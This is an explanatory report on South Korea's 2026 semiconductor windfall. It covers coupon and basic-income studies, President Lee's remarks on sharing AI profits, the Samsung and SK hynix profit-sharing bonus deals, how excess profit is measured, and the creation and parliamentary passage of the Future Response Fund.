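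The results may differ partly because the two teams counted different things. If a family uses a coupon at a corner shop and spends that much less at a supermarket, the shop's sales rise but the family's total spending does not. Both results are close to those for COVID-19 relief payments, for which studies found that 20 to 40 percent of the money became new consumption, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 1 Million Won per Household*.

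A third study is much weaker because it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change in sales was due to the coupons. Han Sunyoung of the Korea Small Business Institute compared card sales at 2.49 million merchants before and after the first round. The Asia Business Daily's *First Round of Consumption Coupons Shows Pronounced Impact on Small Businesses* reported that sales growth in the eligible industries rose from 2.03 to 4.40 percent. The regional results suggest that other factors also affected sales, since growth improved by 16.93 percentage points in Gwangju but only 4.10 in Daegu, another large city outside the capital region. In Jang's study, the largest increase in any district nationwide was 4.30 percent.

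Jang attributed his result to the coupons' expiry date, the limits on where people could use them, the larger amounts for poorer people and the slump. An equal cash dividend during a boom would have none of these features, so it would probably raise spending by less per won. Jang also estimated that the treasury would need almost 26 years to recover the cost through higher tax revenue, which is a poor return if the purpose is growth. But a dividend meant to give citizens their share of a boom could still achieve that purpose if some of them saved the money.

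### The rural basic-income pilot

The rural scheme also began in Gyeonggi. In 2021, when Lee was governor, the province committed 2.7 billion won to a rural trial, according to Cities Today. The national pilot that began under his presidency pays every resident of selected counties, of any age, 150,000 won a month in local vouchers during 2026 and 2027. That is 1.8 million won a year, nearly twice the youth payment. Of the schemes Lee has implemented, this is the closest to a basic income in the strict sense, though it lasts only two years.

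The pilot could show how people use a regular payment, but its effects on population and local trade will be hard to interpret. If 500 people move from a neighbouring county to qualify, the pilot county gains residents and customers, its neighbour loses them, and the national totals stay the same. A national dividend could not attract people in this way, because they would receive it wherever they lived. Similarly, the vouchers keep money in the pilot county that residents might otherwise have spent in the next one.

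### The Economist interview of June 2026

Lee returned to the distribution of AI's profits four weeks after Kim's post, at a press conference on 8 June marking his first year in office. He said he would approach excess profits cautiously but could not pretend the issue didn't exist, and he thought it needed international discussion. Pressian reported him as saying that some people in Silicon Valley favoured a basic income, but that South Korea's companies might all leave if it went first and alone. *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains* (Yi, 2026) also described his worry that pressure to redistribute could drive out foreign investment.

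He sounded much bolder in an interview that The Economist published on 10 June. He suggested paying people a basic income so that the public would get "some of the excess profits", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lee says Iran war makes N. Korea less likely to give up* (2026). *Mixed signals on 'excess profits' sow confusion* (Yoon and Jeon, 2026) reports that he also said enormous excess profits in some industries might make it necessary to re-examine taxation and distribution, and that a basic income could support consumers' ability to spend. Lee may have given the interview before the press conference, so the dates do not show that he changed his mind.

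On 13 May Lee had insisted that Kim meant only excess tax revenue. In the June interview, Lee spoke of the profits themselves and was willing to reconsider the tax system, whereas Kim's proposal left tax rates alone. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because in May Lee was explaining someone else's post and in June he was giving his own view of the future. Still, people who had heard him deny a plan to distribute excess profits had good reason to be confused four weeks later.

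The presidential office said Lee had not been referring to any specific company and had meant a challenge the country might one day face. Herald Business' *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'* took this to mean that he was only repeating his view that the government should use surplus tax revenue efficiently. That reading is too generous, since spending existing revenue well does not require re-examining the tax system. More likely, Lee favours a basic income from AI profits in the long run and did not want to frighten companies in the meantime.

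### An old agenda or a new fiscal question

Asia Business Daily connected Kim's post to Lee's long-standing vision of an AI-based basic society, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Lee had called the Seongnam payment a "dividend" (*baedang*), and Kim used the same word. In 2025 Lee had said that the public should share in what AI produces. Kim's list of possible uses included a basic income for farming and fishing communities, which the government was already testing. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the people's dividend was Lee's old pledge with a new source of money.

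But the proposal differs from that pledge in ways that affect the budget. In 2021 Lee started with a payment to everyone and looked for taxes to fund it, whereas Kim started with expected revenue and asked how to use it, without promising anyone a fixed amount. Any government would have faced that question in 2026, even one that had never supported a basic income. The Future Response Fund, which Lee's government created later that year, did not promise regular cash to every citizen either.

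The windfall explains why Kim raised the subject in May 2026, and Lee's record helps explain why the proposal took the form of a dividend. A fall in chip profits would show how much of Lee's old agenda remains. A government committed to a basic income would have to find other taxes to keep paying it, while a people's dividend on Kim's terms would stop when the excess revenue did. Lee's post of 13 May fits Kim's terms, but his interview with The Economist points towards a basic income.

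## The Samsung bonus agreement and the claims of workers and suppliers

While the government was denying that it wanted a share of the chipmakers' profits, Samsung's unions were demanding 15 percent of the company's operating profit every year. They planned to strike from 21 May 2026, ten days after Kim Yong-beom's post, but settled the night before for somewhat less than they had demanded. Unlike the people's dividend, bonuses come out of profit before tax, so shareholders bear most of the cost.

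### SK hynix's 10 percent

The dispute grew out of a pay deal at Samsung's rival SK hynix. In September 2025, SK hynix promised its employees 10 percent of operating profit each year for ten years and dropped a bonus cap of 1,000 percent of monthly base salary. Employees would receive 80 percent of each bonus at once and the rest over two years. Union delegates approved the deal with a record 95.4 percent in favor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th*.

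Then chip prices rose. On an operating profit of 250 trillion won, the average bonus would be 710 million won, as Cho and Song (2026), in *SK Hanik, with '700 Million Performance Bonuses,' Agrees to Pay 60%*, calculated. (The "Hanik" in the headline is a mistranslation of hynix.)

SK hynix's management reopened its bonus deal within a year. It first proposed to pay 60 percent of the bonus in shares, but the production workers' unions voted this down. In September 2026 they accepted half in shares and half in cash, with only 57.08 percent voting in favour, according to *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026). Some employees founded a new union in protest because the company had promised to pay the bonus in cash for ten years.

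### The strike threat at Samsung

Samsung capped its ordinary bonus at half of an employee's annual salary. The unions wanted to abolish the cap and write the 15 percent into a binding agreement. Fifteen percent of a 300 trillion won operating profit is 45 trillion won. The Korea Times reported that Samsung refused because it thought such payments would endanger the company's future.

Nearly 48,000 workers were ready to walk out for 18 days. Samsung obtained a court order requiring 7,087 of them to keep working, according to Engadget's *Samsung faces strike from nearly 48,000 union workers*. Quartz (2026) reported that the order was meant to protect equipment and materials from damage, and that each of the two main unions faced a penalty of 100 million won for every day it disobeyed.

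Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon, a former head of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, then mediated in person. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) called this highly unusual for a cabinet minister. Kim said both sides had asked him to step in, and that neither had much experience of such talks because Samsung had long refused to deal with unions. The two sides signed a tentative agreement on 20 May.

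### What one employee would receive

The agreement created a special bonus for the chip division, which employs about 78,000 people, a little over 60 percent of Samsung's workforce. The division shares out 10.5 percent of "business performance", a measure that management and the union choose together. Published estimates assume that this measure will equal operating profit.

Forty percent of the money goes to everyone in the division. The other 60 percent goes to the business units that make a profit, which in 2026 means memory. Staff in shared departments, such as research or plant operations, receive 70 percent of the memory rate. The calculation for an employee in the memory business, at an operating profit of 300 trillion won, is as follows.

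1. The pool is 10.5 percent of 300 trillion, or 31.5 trillion won.
2. Two-fifths of it, 12.6 trillion, divided among 78,000 people gives about 160 million won each.
3. The remaining 18.9 trillion goes to 28,000 memory staff and 30,000 people in shared departments. The second group counts at 0.7, so there are 49,000 full shares of about 390 million won each.
4. An employee on a salary of 100 million won can also receive up to 50 million from the ordinary bonus.

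| Million won, rounded | Memory | Shared departments | Contract chipmaking and chip design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 28,000 | 30,000 | about 20,000 |
| Division-wide part | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Business-unit part | 390 | 270 | 0 |
| Ordinary bonus, at most | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 480 | 160 |

The headcounts and the method come from Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Enters the Era of 600 Million Won Bonuses* (2026), whose English text wrongly gives the profit as 30 trillion won. The widely reported bonus of 600 million won is therefore right for memory staff but not for the whole division. Sobhan (2026) wrote in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* that all 78,000 employees could receive about $370,000 each. That would cost about 43 trillion won, well over the amount in the pool.

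Including the ordinary bonus, the division would share out nearly 12 percent of operating profit, about four-fifths of what the unions had demanded. Samsung pays the special bonus in its own shares, after deducting income tax. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the memory employee's 550 million won becomes shares worth 330 million won. The employee can sell a third of the shares immediately, another third after a year and the rest after two years, so a fall in chip shares would also reduce the value of the bonus.

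The scheme runs for ten years, provided the chip division earns an operating profit of 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics management and union reach tentative wage deal, halt general strike*. Unless the full text contains a sliding scale, a memory employee would receive a special bonus of about 365 million won on a profit of 200 trillion won and nothing on 199 trillion.

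Shareholders have a better case here than they had against the people's dividend. A pool of 31.5 trillion won costs them about 23.6 trillion, since the company would otherwise have paid a quarter of the money in corporate tax. One shareholder group threatened to sue Samsung, arguing that the company needs a shareholder vote to promise employees part of its profit before tax and dividends. Individual shareholders have sued the chief executive of SK hynix, Kwak Noh-jung, on similar grounds. Companies also pay wages before dividends, and nobody expects shareholders to vote on those, but a fixed percentage of profit for ten years looks more like part-ownership than a wage.

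### Divisions within Samsung

Union members approved the agreement on 27 May, with 73.7 percent in favour on a turnout of 95.5 percent. In the largest union, whose members mostly make chips, 80.6 percent voted in favour. But in a second union, with more members from the phone and appliance division, only 21.1 percent did, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics wage deal approved with 73.7 percent support, easing strike fears*. Employees in that division receive a special bonus of 6 million won in shares, about a hundredth of what memory staff can expect. A third union, made up mainly of phone and appliance workers, asked a court to stop the vote because the largest union had excluded it.

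Many members left Samsung's largest union after the deal. Membership fell from a peak of more than 76,000 to 58,270 on 4 June, which was no longer a majority of Samsung's employees (Kim Si-so, 2026, *Samsung's Largest Union Loses Its Majority*). By August, a union on the phone and appliance side was demanding the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares for each employee, which would have been worth 279 million won at the 12 May closing price. Samsung defended the gap between its divisions by pointing to their different results (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*).

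Staff in the loss-making chip units get far larger bonuses in 2026 than workers in the phone business, which is not losing money. But from the 2027 bonus on, a loss-making unit will receive only 60 percent of the division-wide rate, or about 100 million won per person at the same profit. Kim Young-hoon warned that the bonus gap between memory and the other chip businesses could drive some engineers in contract chipmaking to leave. Samsung needs those engineers if it wants to depend less on memory.

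Unions at other companies asked for similar formulas. In June, workers at the internet company Kakao held the first strike in its history over bonuses.

### Suppliers and subcontracted workers

The agreement did not cover employees of Samsung's roughly 1,700 suppliers, or the cleaners and maintenance workers whom contractors employ at its plants. The minimum wage for 2027 is 10,700 won an hour, or about 27 million won a year for full-time work. A cleaner on that wage would need about 22 years to earn what a memory employee could receive as a bonus for 2026. Kwon Soon-won, who heads the commission that sets the minimum wage, said such workers had also contributed to the chipmakers' performance.

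Before the settlement, labour experts feared that the union's demands would widen the gap between secure employees of large companies and everyone else, according to Jung (2026) in *Samsung Electronics strike raises concerns over deepening labor polarization*. Yang Kyung-soo, head of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, wanted to extend collective bargaining over the profits to subcontracted workers. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, told its members that profit distribution was not a subject for collective bargaining.

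The suppliers' claim resembles Kim Yong-beom's argument that the whole nation built the chip industry, but it is more specific, because a company that makes a component for Samsung's chips has made a traceable contribution to the profit. The difficulty is deciding which suppliers count. An unnamed chip industry official asked Jung whether companies that sell Samsung furniture or office supplies should count as contributors too.

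Bargaining power explains the Samsung bonus better than contribution does. Memory staff could halt production worth billions of dollars, while a small supplier that withholds its parts risks losing its main customer. Someone who thinks pay should depend on contribution therefore has reason to object to the agreement, even if the memory staff deserve a large bonus.

### Social solidarity wages and the minister's speech in Geneva

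On 27 May, a week after mediating the deal, Kim Young-hoon said that only "social dialogue" among government, employers, unions and others affected could settle how to distribute large companies' excess profits across society. He called his idea a "social solidarity wage", after Nordic models.

In Sweden's version, unions and employers negotiated similar pay for similar work across the whole economy, whatever each company earned. This raised pay at weak companies and held it down at the most profitable ones. Lee Jeong-hoon (2026) argued in *What the Debate on Excess Profits Is Missing* that the Swedish approach had failed and did not suit South Korea. Its unsuitability is hard to dispute, since South Korean unions mostly bargain with one company at a time and no body could set pay for Samsung and its suppliers together. The Samsung agreement also did the opposite by tying pay more closely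 to each business unit's profit.

Other ministers objected within days. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan wrote on 29 May that chip profits should go into productive reinvestment, and the finance and budget ministers also put investment first. The presidential office declined to take a side. The labour ministry then postponed a planned forum on solidarity wages indefinitely, according to Herald Business' *Ministers diverge on what to do with semiconductor boom earnings*.

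In a Reuters interview carried in The Standard's *South Korea labour minister calls on tech firms*, Kim Young-hoon said companies that beat their profit targets should consider sharing the after-tax surplus with suppliers and their workers, perhaps by paying suppliers more. The opposition called this dangerous state intervention. Kim replied that it was reinvestment, not communism, because stronger suppliers would make Samsung more competitive.

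If Samsung paid its suppliers more for parts, the suppliers would benefit, but their workers' pay would not necessarily rise. Suppose a supplier with 300 employees sells Samsung parts worth 100 billion won a year. If Samsung pays 3 percent more, the supplier earns an extra 3 billion won, enough to give each employee 10 million, but the owner could instead keep the money or buy a machine. Ahn Jong-ki of Korea University suggested giving companies that raise subcontractors' pay advantages in tax, regulation and public procurement. His plan would encourage raises without dictating wages, which Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, said the government has no legal power to do.

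Kim Young-hoon took the argument to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, in Geneva on 10 June. He had spoken there in 2010 as a union leader and now led the government's delegation. He said that workers, companies, subcontractors and local communities should all share the benefits of AI, and that distributing them fairly would lead to reinvestment and growth. Herald Business reported that he called this a "new social contract" but conceded that nobody could yet define it precisely. He named no sum or mechanism in the speech. According to Herald Business' *Kim Young-hoon pushes back on 'communist' criticism*, he told another interviewer that proposing a mechanism himself would make dialogue impossible.

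The ministry finally held its forum on 14 July, but under a broader title about AI and social innovation. Lee Ji-min (2026), in *Employers' "Flexible Labour Market" vs Unions' "Redistribution of Excess Profit"*, described the change as a step back that left less room to discuss chip bonuses. Kim Young-hoon told the forum that towns that had endured disputes over power lines had also helped build the industry. According to iNews24, the ministry planned to publish a green paper setting out questions for public discussion, and then to consult unions, employers, academics, young people and workers without a union.

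The green paper does not seem to have appeared by early December. In September the ministry proposed a social dialogue on a different subject, a bill for special economic zones that might exempt some employers from the 52-hour limit on the working week, Ko Hong-ju reported for the news agency Newsis. Those talks were about to start in early November, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo. By then, the union confederation that had wanted to discuss sharing profits was trying to protect existing limits on working hours.

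A proposal to give farmers and fishermen their share made no more visible progress. The lawmaker Moon Geum-joo had suggested expanding the rural community coexistence fund, which collects voluntary contributions from companies. The idea had the advantage of using an existing fund, but expanding it would require either the companies' goodwill or a new legal duty to pay.

### How to measure excess profit

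Sharing excess profit requires calculating it, and definitions differ. Jung Heung-jun, a labour scholar who spoke at the July forum, said officials were using "excess profit" to mean profits far above a company's own past performance. Economists more often mean a return above the cost of capital, which is the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. Kim Young-hoon spoke of profit above the company's targets, after tax.

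The imaginary chipmaker from the background section shows how much these measures differ. It earns an operating profit of 400 billion won, pays 25 percent tax and has no debt, so its net profit is 300 billion. Suppose its operating profit averaged 120 billion won in earlier years and its target for this year was 200 billion. Its investors have put in 1,200 billion won and expect 10 percent a year after tax, which requires the same 160 billion won in pre-tax profit assumed in the earlier example.

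| Measure | Calculation | Excess profit, billion won |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit above past average | 400 − 120 | 280 |
| Net profit above past average | 300 − 90 | 210 |
| Return above the cost of capital | 300 − 10% of 1,200 | 180 |
| Profit above target, after tax | 75% of (400 − 200) | 150 |

The largest figure is nearly twice the smallest. Each measure also depends on a number someone has to choose. If investors in such a risky industry expect a return of 15 percent instead of 10, the return above the cost of capital falls from 180 billion won to 120 billion. A company that has to share profits above its target can share less by setting a higher target.

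The choice of period may matter even more. If the chipmaker's operating profit is only 40 billion won in each of the next three years, its net profit is 30 billion a year, 90 billion less than investors expect each year. Over all four years, it falls 90 billion won short of the cost of capital, despite the large excess profit in the first. Yoon Dong-yeol of Konkuk University raised the same difficulty at the forum when he pointed to the industry's booms and slumps.

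Samsung had based its ordinary bonus on the return above the cost of capital, which it called "economic value added". The agreement replaced this with 10 percent of operating profit for the chip division. The other division can choose between that and 20 percent of economic value added, according to Financial News (2026). For the imaginary chipmaker, the two formulas give similar bonus pools in the good year, 40 billion and 36 billion won. In a poor year, the operating profit formula gives 4 billion won and the other gives nothing. Employees can also look up operating profit in the published accounts, while management has to estimate the cost of capital.

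Kim Young-hoon described Samsung's ordinary bonus as an existing way to share excess profit. The new special bonus shares total profit instead. Once profit passes 200 trillion won, employees receive 10.5 percent of all of it, including the first 200 trillion. On a profit of 300 trillion won, they would receive 31.5 trillion won, compared with 10.5 trillion if the bonus applied only to the excess. Management and the union could agree on a formula without defining excess profit because they only had to settle how much to pay.

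### The employers' objection

Son Kyung-shik, head of the Korea Enterprises Federation, said in Geneva on 10 June that excessive bonus demands at companies that already paid well would harm long-term growth and widen wage gaps, according to Herald Business' *Korean business community representative addresses ILO General Conference*. By 1 July Samsung and SK had pledged a combined 4,755 trillion won for chip plants and AI infrastructure, partly to support the government's plans for the regions. The total is almost seven times the chip companies' expected operating profit for 2026. An industry official quoted in Nam's *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge* (2026) feared that calls to share profits would reduce the incentive to invest.

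The Bank of Korea estimated that 266 trillion won of the windfall was left over after investment, so companies were not short of cash in 2026. Samsung was planning to buy back 90 trillion won of its own shares, according to industry sources cited in TechNews' *Pay Deal Settled, Samsung Reportedly Plans 90 Trillion Won Buyback* (2026). It may need some of those shares for the bonuses, but most would remain even if the bonuses used the full 31.5 trillion won. Money returned to shareholders, like money paid to workers, is not available for new plants.

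The objection is stronger over a longer period, because the pledges would absorb years of record profits and the industry has rarely had two record years in a row. The Samsung bonus does relatively little harm in a slump because it stops when profit falls below the threshold.

The official's point about incentives depends on how profit is measured. Suppose a new plant costs 1 trillion won and should earn 120 billion won a year after tax, while investors require 100 billion. If the company must give away half of the 20 billion in excess profit, it keeps 110 billion and still builds the plant. If it must give away 20 percent of the whole profit, it doesn't build the plant, because the 96 billion it would keep is less than investors require.

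Suppose instead that the plant is risky, and is equally likely to earn 240 billion won or nothing in any year. It still earns 120 billion on average, but the company must share half of the excess in a good year, which is 70 billion. The company therefore keeps only 85 billion on average and won't build. Critics who ask why companies should share profits when nobody shares their losses thus have a sound economic point. A scheme could address it by letting companies deduct the shortfall of bad years from the excess of good ones, much as they already deduct past losses from taxable profit.

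## The Future Response Fund

On 5 July 2026 the presidential office announced a fund for tax revenue from the chip boom. Kang Hoon-sik, President Lee's chief of staff, told the Democratic Party that the government would invest the money for future generations. He listed three "megaprojects" in chips, data centres and physical AI (AI that runs robots and other machines), along with help with housing, jobs and start-ups for people in their twenties and thirties (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*).

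Two days later Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's fiscal planning adviser, said the fund would have its own law (Park Ji-won, 2026, *Blue House: Future Response Fund to Be Created by Special Law*). The fund probably grew out of the review that Kim Yong-beom had reportedly requested from Ryu and other aides in May. The presidential office had denied the review.

Lee presented the plan himself on 13 July. He promised that the fruits of the AI boom would be "returned to all people", according to The Korea Times' *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue* (2026). Kim had used almost the same words in May, but Lee meant investments that would raise economic growth.

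### How the trend line works

By early July, the government had stopped calling the money "excess" tax revenue, partly because spending excess tax revenue requires a supplementary budget, according to Segye Ilbo. But in August, KDI's *Economic Growth Strategy for the Second Half of 2026* (2026), an issue of a magazine that the economic ministries edit jointly, still defined the fund as a store of excess tax revenue.

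The trend rule applies to "internal tax", which means national taxes other than customs duties and a few earmarked taxes. In mid-August, Asia Business Daily's *Will the Future Response Fund Exceed 100 Trillion Won* calculated that, at the long-term average growth rate of 6.1 percent, internal tax would rise from 368 trillion won in the 2026 supplementary budget to about 390 trillion in 2027. Whatever the government budgeted above that would go into the fund, and the newspaper expected this excess to be 60 to 85 trillion won. Two weeks later the government put the amount at 158.5 trillion, which implies internal tax of roughly 549 trillion.

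In a smaller example covering several years, suppose a country collects 100 in internal tax in a normal year and its revenue trend rises 6 percent a year. It spends 10 a year from its fund on projects and uses the fund to fill the gap when revenue drops below the trend.

| Year | Trend | Budgeted tax | Into the fund | Projects | Filling the gap | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 34 |
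| 2 | 112 | 140 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 52 |
| 3 | 119 | 115 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 38 |
| 4 | 126 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Savings from two boom years cover the shortfalls in two bad years. If tax revenue recovers only to 115 in the fifth year, the country needs 29 from the fund, which has only 12 left.

The example keeps the trend growth rate fixed, but a ten-year average changes as new years enter it. Nine years of 6 percent growth followed by one of 50 percent give an average of about 10 percent. If the ministry updates the trend line every year, a boom will make it steeper, and less of the revenue in the following years will count as above trend. The government would then save less the longer a boom lasts, and put more of the money into ordinary spending that is hard to cut later.

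### From 162.3 trillion won to 201.5 trillion

The cabinet approved 162.3 trillion won for the fund on 1 September. Most of it was above-trend revenue, but 3.8 trillion came from other sources, including deposits from special accounts, according to Lim Yong-woo (2026) in *201.5 Trillion Won 'Future Response Fund' Sets Sail*.

The fund then grew because 2026 revenue was also higher than expected. Lee Dae-hee (2026) reported in *Tax Revenue at Record High on Chip Boom* that the government raised its 2026 national tax forecast at the end of September to 478.6 trillion won, about 63 trillion more than it had predicted in March. Internal tax made up 56.2 trillion of the increase. This was excess tax revenue in the usual sense, separate from the above-trend revenue expected in 2027.

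The government set aside 5 trillion won of the 56.2 trillion to reduce borrowing and 10.8 trillion for local governments. That left up to 40.4 trillion for the fund, which would have brought it to 202.7 trillion. Shortfalls elsewhere in the budget and changes in parliament reduced the final figure to 201.5 trillion.

| Trillion won | Proposed, 1 September | Enacted, 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in 2027 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
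| Reserve | 104.4 | 129.2 |
| Remainder | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Total | 162.3 | 201.5 |

The remainder in the September plan was meant to replace new government bonds. The larger remainder in December probably also includes 6.9 trillion won for projects parliament moved out of the fund and 4.1 trillion won for spending it added elsewhere.

Press reports in September gave several other figures for the reserve. Financial News' *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year* (2026) gave 116.9 trillion won, which is everything except the 45.4 trillion for projects. Its *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026) gave 109.4 trillion, which also leaves out 7.5 trillion of reserves held inside the four spending accounts. Only 104.4 trillion is comparable with the 129.2 trillion in the enacted budget.

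The finance ministry is also planning a strategic sovereign wealth fund that would use excess tax revenue, BizHanKook reported. It is separate from the Future Response Fund, which the budget ministry runs.

### The four spending areas

The fund has a general account, which collects and manages the money, and four accounts that spend it.

| Account | Spending in 2027, trillion won | Projects in the September plan |
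|---|---|---|
| Youth | 6.4 | Help with first jobs, public rental housing |
| Growth industries | 13.7 | Advanced AI models, water for a chip complex in the south-west |
| Regions | 9.8 | Growth grants, local service centres, hotel construction |
| Education and talent | 9.0 | Full scholarships at regional national universities, internships |

The youth account lost the most in parliament. The September plan gave it 13.3 trillion won, including some reserves. Parliament moved 11 projects to the general budget and other funds, including a child allowance, grants for marriages and births, and rental housing for young people. The government will still pay for these programmes. Parliament also added five projects to the fund, including 1 trillion won to repair old school buildings.

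That 11 projects moved so easily suggests that the government had not thought hard about what belonged in the fund. Lee Hyo-jung (2026) gives further evidence of this in *Excess Tax Revenue of '50 Trillion Won Plus' This Year*, counting 125 of the 131 spending projects in the September plan that received at least what the ministries had asked for. Budget offices usually turn down more requests than that, and ministries had good reason to ask for money from a new fund with 45 trillion won to spend.

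Education is the most contentious area because the fund came with a change in how the state pays for schools. Since 1972 local education offices have received a fixed share of internal tax, most recently 20.79 percent. From 2027 the grant will depend on economic growth and the number of school-age children. Asia Business Daily estimated in August that schools would get about 80 trillion won in 2027, slightly more than in 2026 but about 20 trillion less than under the old rule. The government later put the saving at 32 trillion. Part of the saving goes to the fund's education account, mainly for universities, early childhood education and lifelong learning. A coalition of 254 education groups wanted the account to support primary and secondary schools too.

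The government has a good case for ending the link, since the number of pupils does not rise when memory chip prices do. But the same reasoning applies to the fund's own projects, because a chip boom is not a reason to build hotels in the regions in 2027.

The bill also allowed local governments to spend a subsidy budgeted for 2027 as late as 2029 if they had an unavoidable reason for the delay, according to *Future Fund's Regional Subsidies Can Be Used for Three Years* (Lee Se-won, 2026). The budget ministry said disputes over building sites often hold up regional projects. Ordinarily, a fund can carry money over for only one year, and only if it has already signed a contract or made a similar commitment.

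### The reserve and who controls it

A vice minister, Jo Yong-beom, compared the reserve to a dam that would hold back revenue for later. He said the government's general account cannot do this because its money has to be spent within the year. The government planned to choose an agency to manage the reserve and to allow investment in shares and bonds as well as bank deposits. If tax revenue fell short, the reserve would make up some of the difference.

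The government also wanted to use the reserve for new policies without a supplementary budget. The People Power Party objected strongly, and one of its officials told Financial News that even a 1 trillion won supplementary budget has to go through committees and a full vote (*Ahead of Review of the 162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund*, 2026). Both parties called the fund a reservoir. Shin Jin-young (*Parties Clash over Future Response Fund*, 2026) reported that the Democratic Party meant one that would stabilise the budget, while the opposition meant one that would evade parliament.

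The bill also let the government change spending on any major item by up to 30 percent without asking parliament. That is the limit for South Korea's financial funds, such as those that make or guarantee loans, while the limit for funds that pay for projects is 20 percent. The Future Response Fund does both kinds of work, but hotels, scholarships and job support are projects, so 20 percent was the better precedent.

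Parliament's finance committee warned in a review in early October that the fund's revenue was unstable, that the government had wide discretion over the fund and that parliament's control was weak, Segye Ilbo reported. At a hearing on 30 October, the Democratic Party lawmaker Jung Tae-ho replied that the head of the International Monetary Fund had praised the fund as a suitable tool, the newspaper said. The praise may be a fair endorsement of saving in a boom, but it does not settle how much of the money the government should control.

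### The bargain of 2 December

The two main parties were still deadlocked on 1 December, the day before the legal deadline for the budget. They reached a deal the next morning. Cho Jung-hoon of iNews24 reported that the opposition accepted the fund in return for tighter limits on the government.

- The fund's project spending fell from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.
- The share of an item that the government can change on its own fell from 30 percent to 20 percent.
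- The law allowed the government to repay state bonds from the reserve, outside the 20 percent limit.
- New bond issuance fell by a further 5 trillion won, for a total cut of 17.5 trillion from earlier plans.
- Local governments got back about 10 trillion won in grants.

The money for local governments is almost certainly the 10.8 trillion that the government deducted from the 2026 excess, because that equals their usual 19.24 percent share of 56.2 trillion. If so, the opposition won back for local governments what they would have received under the old rules.

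The new limit reduced the most the government could have moved from 13.6 trillion won under its own bill to 7.8 trillion under the law. Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, still thought 20 percent was a lot of money, though the government could move that much only by changing every item as far as allowed.

Parliament passed the fund's law that night by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions (Edaily, *Future Response Fund Act Passes Plenary Session*, 2026). The budget passed by 181 to 34, with 36 abstentions (Cho Jung-hoon, *825 Trillion Won Budget Meets Deadline for Second Year*, 2026). The difference suggests that many opposition lawmakers could accept the spending but not the fund.

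Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that committee review of the fund's law had practically stopped. By his account, a small group that keeps no minutes took over the disputed projects, and the floor leaders of the two big parties settled the rest in private. The finance committee did publish its concerns in October, and the 20 percent limit addresses one of them. But nobody outside those talks can tell why some projects stayed in the fund and others moved, which is a poor start when critics were already worried about parliamentary control.

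### Saving while borrowing

Several economists objected that the state was building up a reserve and issuing new debt at the same time. Hwang Sung-hyun of Incheon National University called this the fund's fundamental problem in Park Kwang-on's *825 Trillion Won Budget Revises Future Fund* (2026). Kim Woo-cheol of the University of Seoul added that the new power to repay bonds made little sense, because the government would be repaying debt with borrowed money.

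In its September plan, the government expected a deficit of 0.1 percent of GDP, or about 3 trillion won, by its main measure, which leaves out social insurance funds. Money put into the reserve does not count as spending, so adding 104 trillion won to it would require the government to borrow roughly that much.

Whether this is unwise depends on what the reserve earns. If the government borrows 100 trillion won at 3 percent and earns 5 percent, it gains 2 trillion a year. If it puts half the money in shares and they fall 30 percent, it loses 15 trillion, more than seven years of gains. Korean shares would be an especially bad choice, because a chip slump would reduce the reserve and tax revenue at the same time.

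The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, said the reserve could earn more than the government pays on its bonds. He also argued that using all the money to repay debt would force the government to pay higher interest when it next issued bonds, according to Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026). His second point is weak because investors do not usually demand higher interest from a government for owing less, though rates may rise for other reasons.

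The presidential office gave a better reply in Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae* (2026), where an official said that cutting debt sharply one year and borrowing heavily the next would not be stable debt management. A reserve lets the government respond to a slump without first selling many bonds. But the government could get much of that benefit from a smaller reserve, and 129 trillion won is nearly a quarter of the national tax it expects to collect in 2027.

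The same official repeated Lee's argument that it makes sense to spend 100,000 won today if it creates 1 million won tomorrow. Few public projects earn ten times their cost, however, and the government accepted nearly everything the ministries asked for.

The opposition's alternative also has a drawback, because paying down debt with all of the windfall would leave nothing extra for the young or the regions. South Korea's debt is also not out of control. The final budget puts it at 1,509.5 trillion won, or 48.0 percent of GDP, down from 51.6 percent in the original 2026 budget. The ratio falls mainly because the boom has made GDP larger, so a slump could push it up again.

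### When the boom revenue stops

Lim reported that parliament's budget office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. If no new money came in after 2027, the reserve could pay for projects at the 2027 level for a little over three years. That assumes the government did not also need the reserve for its other purpose, making up for falling tax revenue.

At a forum on 27 August, Park Myung-ho, an economist at Hongik University, advised against using the money for welfare and other commitments that continue every year. In December, parliament partly went against this advice when it added a net 4.1 trillion won to the budget, using money from the fund. The additions included childcare, job support and allowances for veterans, and families will expect childcare support in 2029 regardless of memory chip prices.

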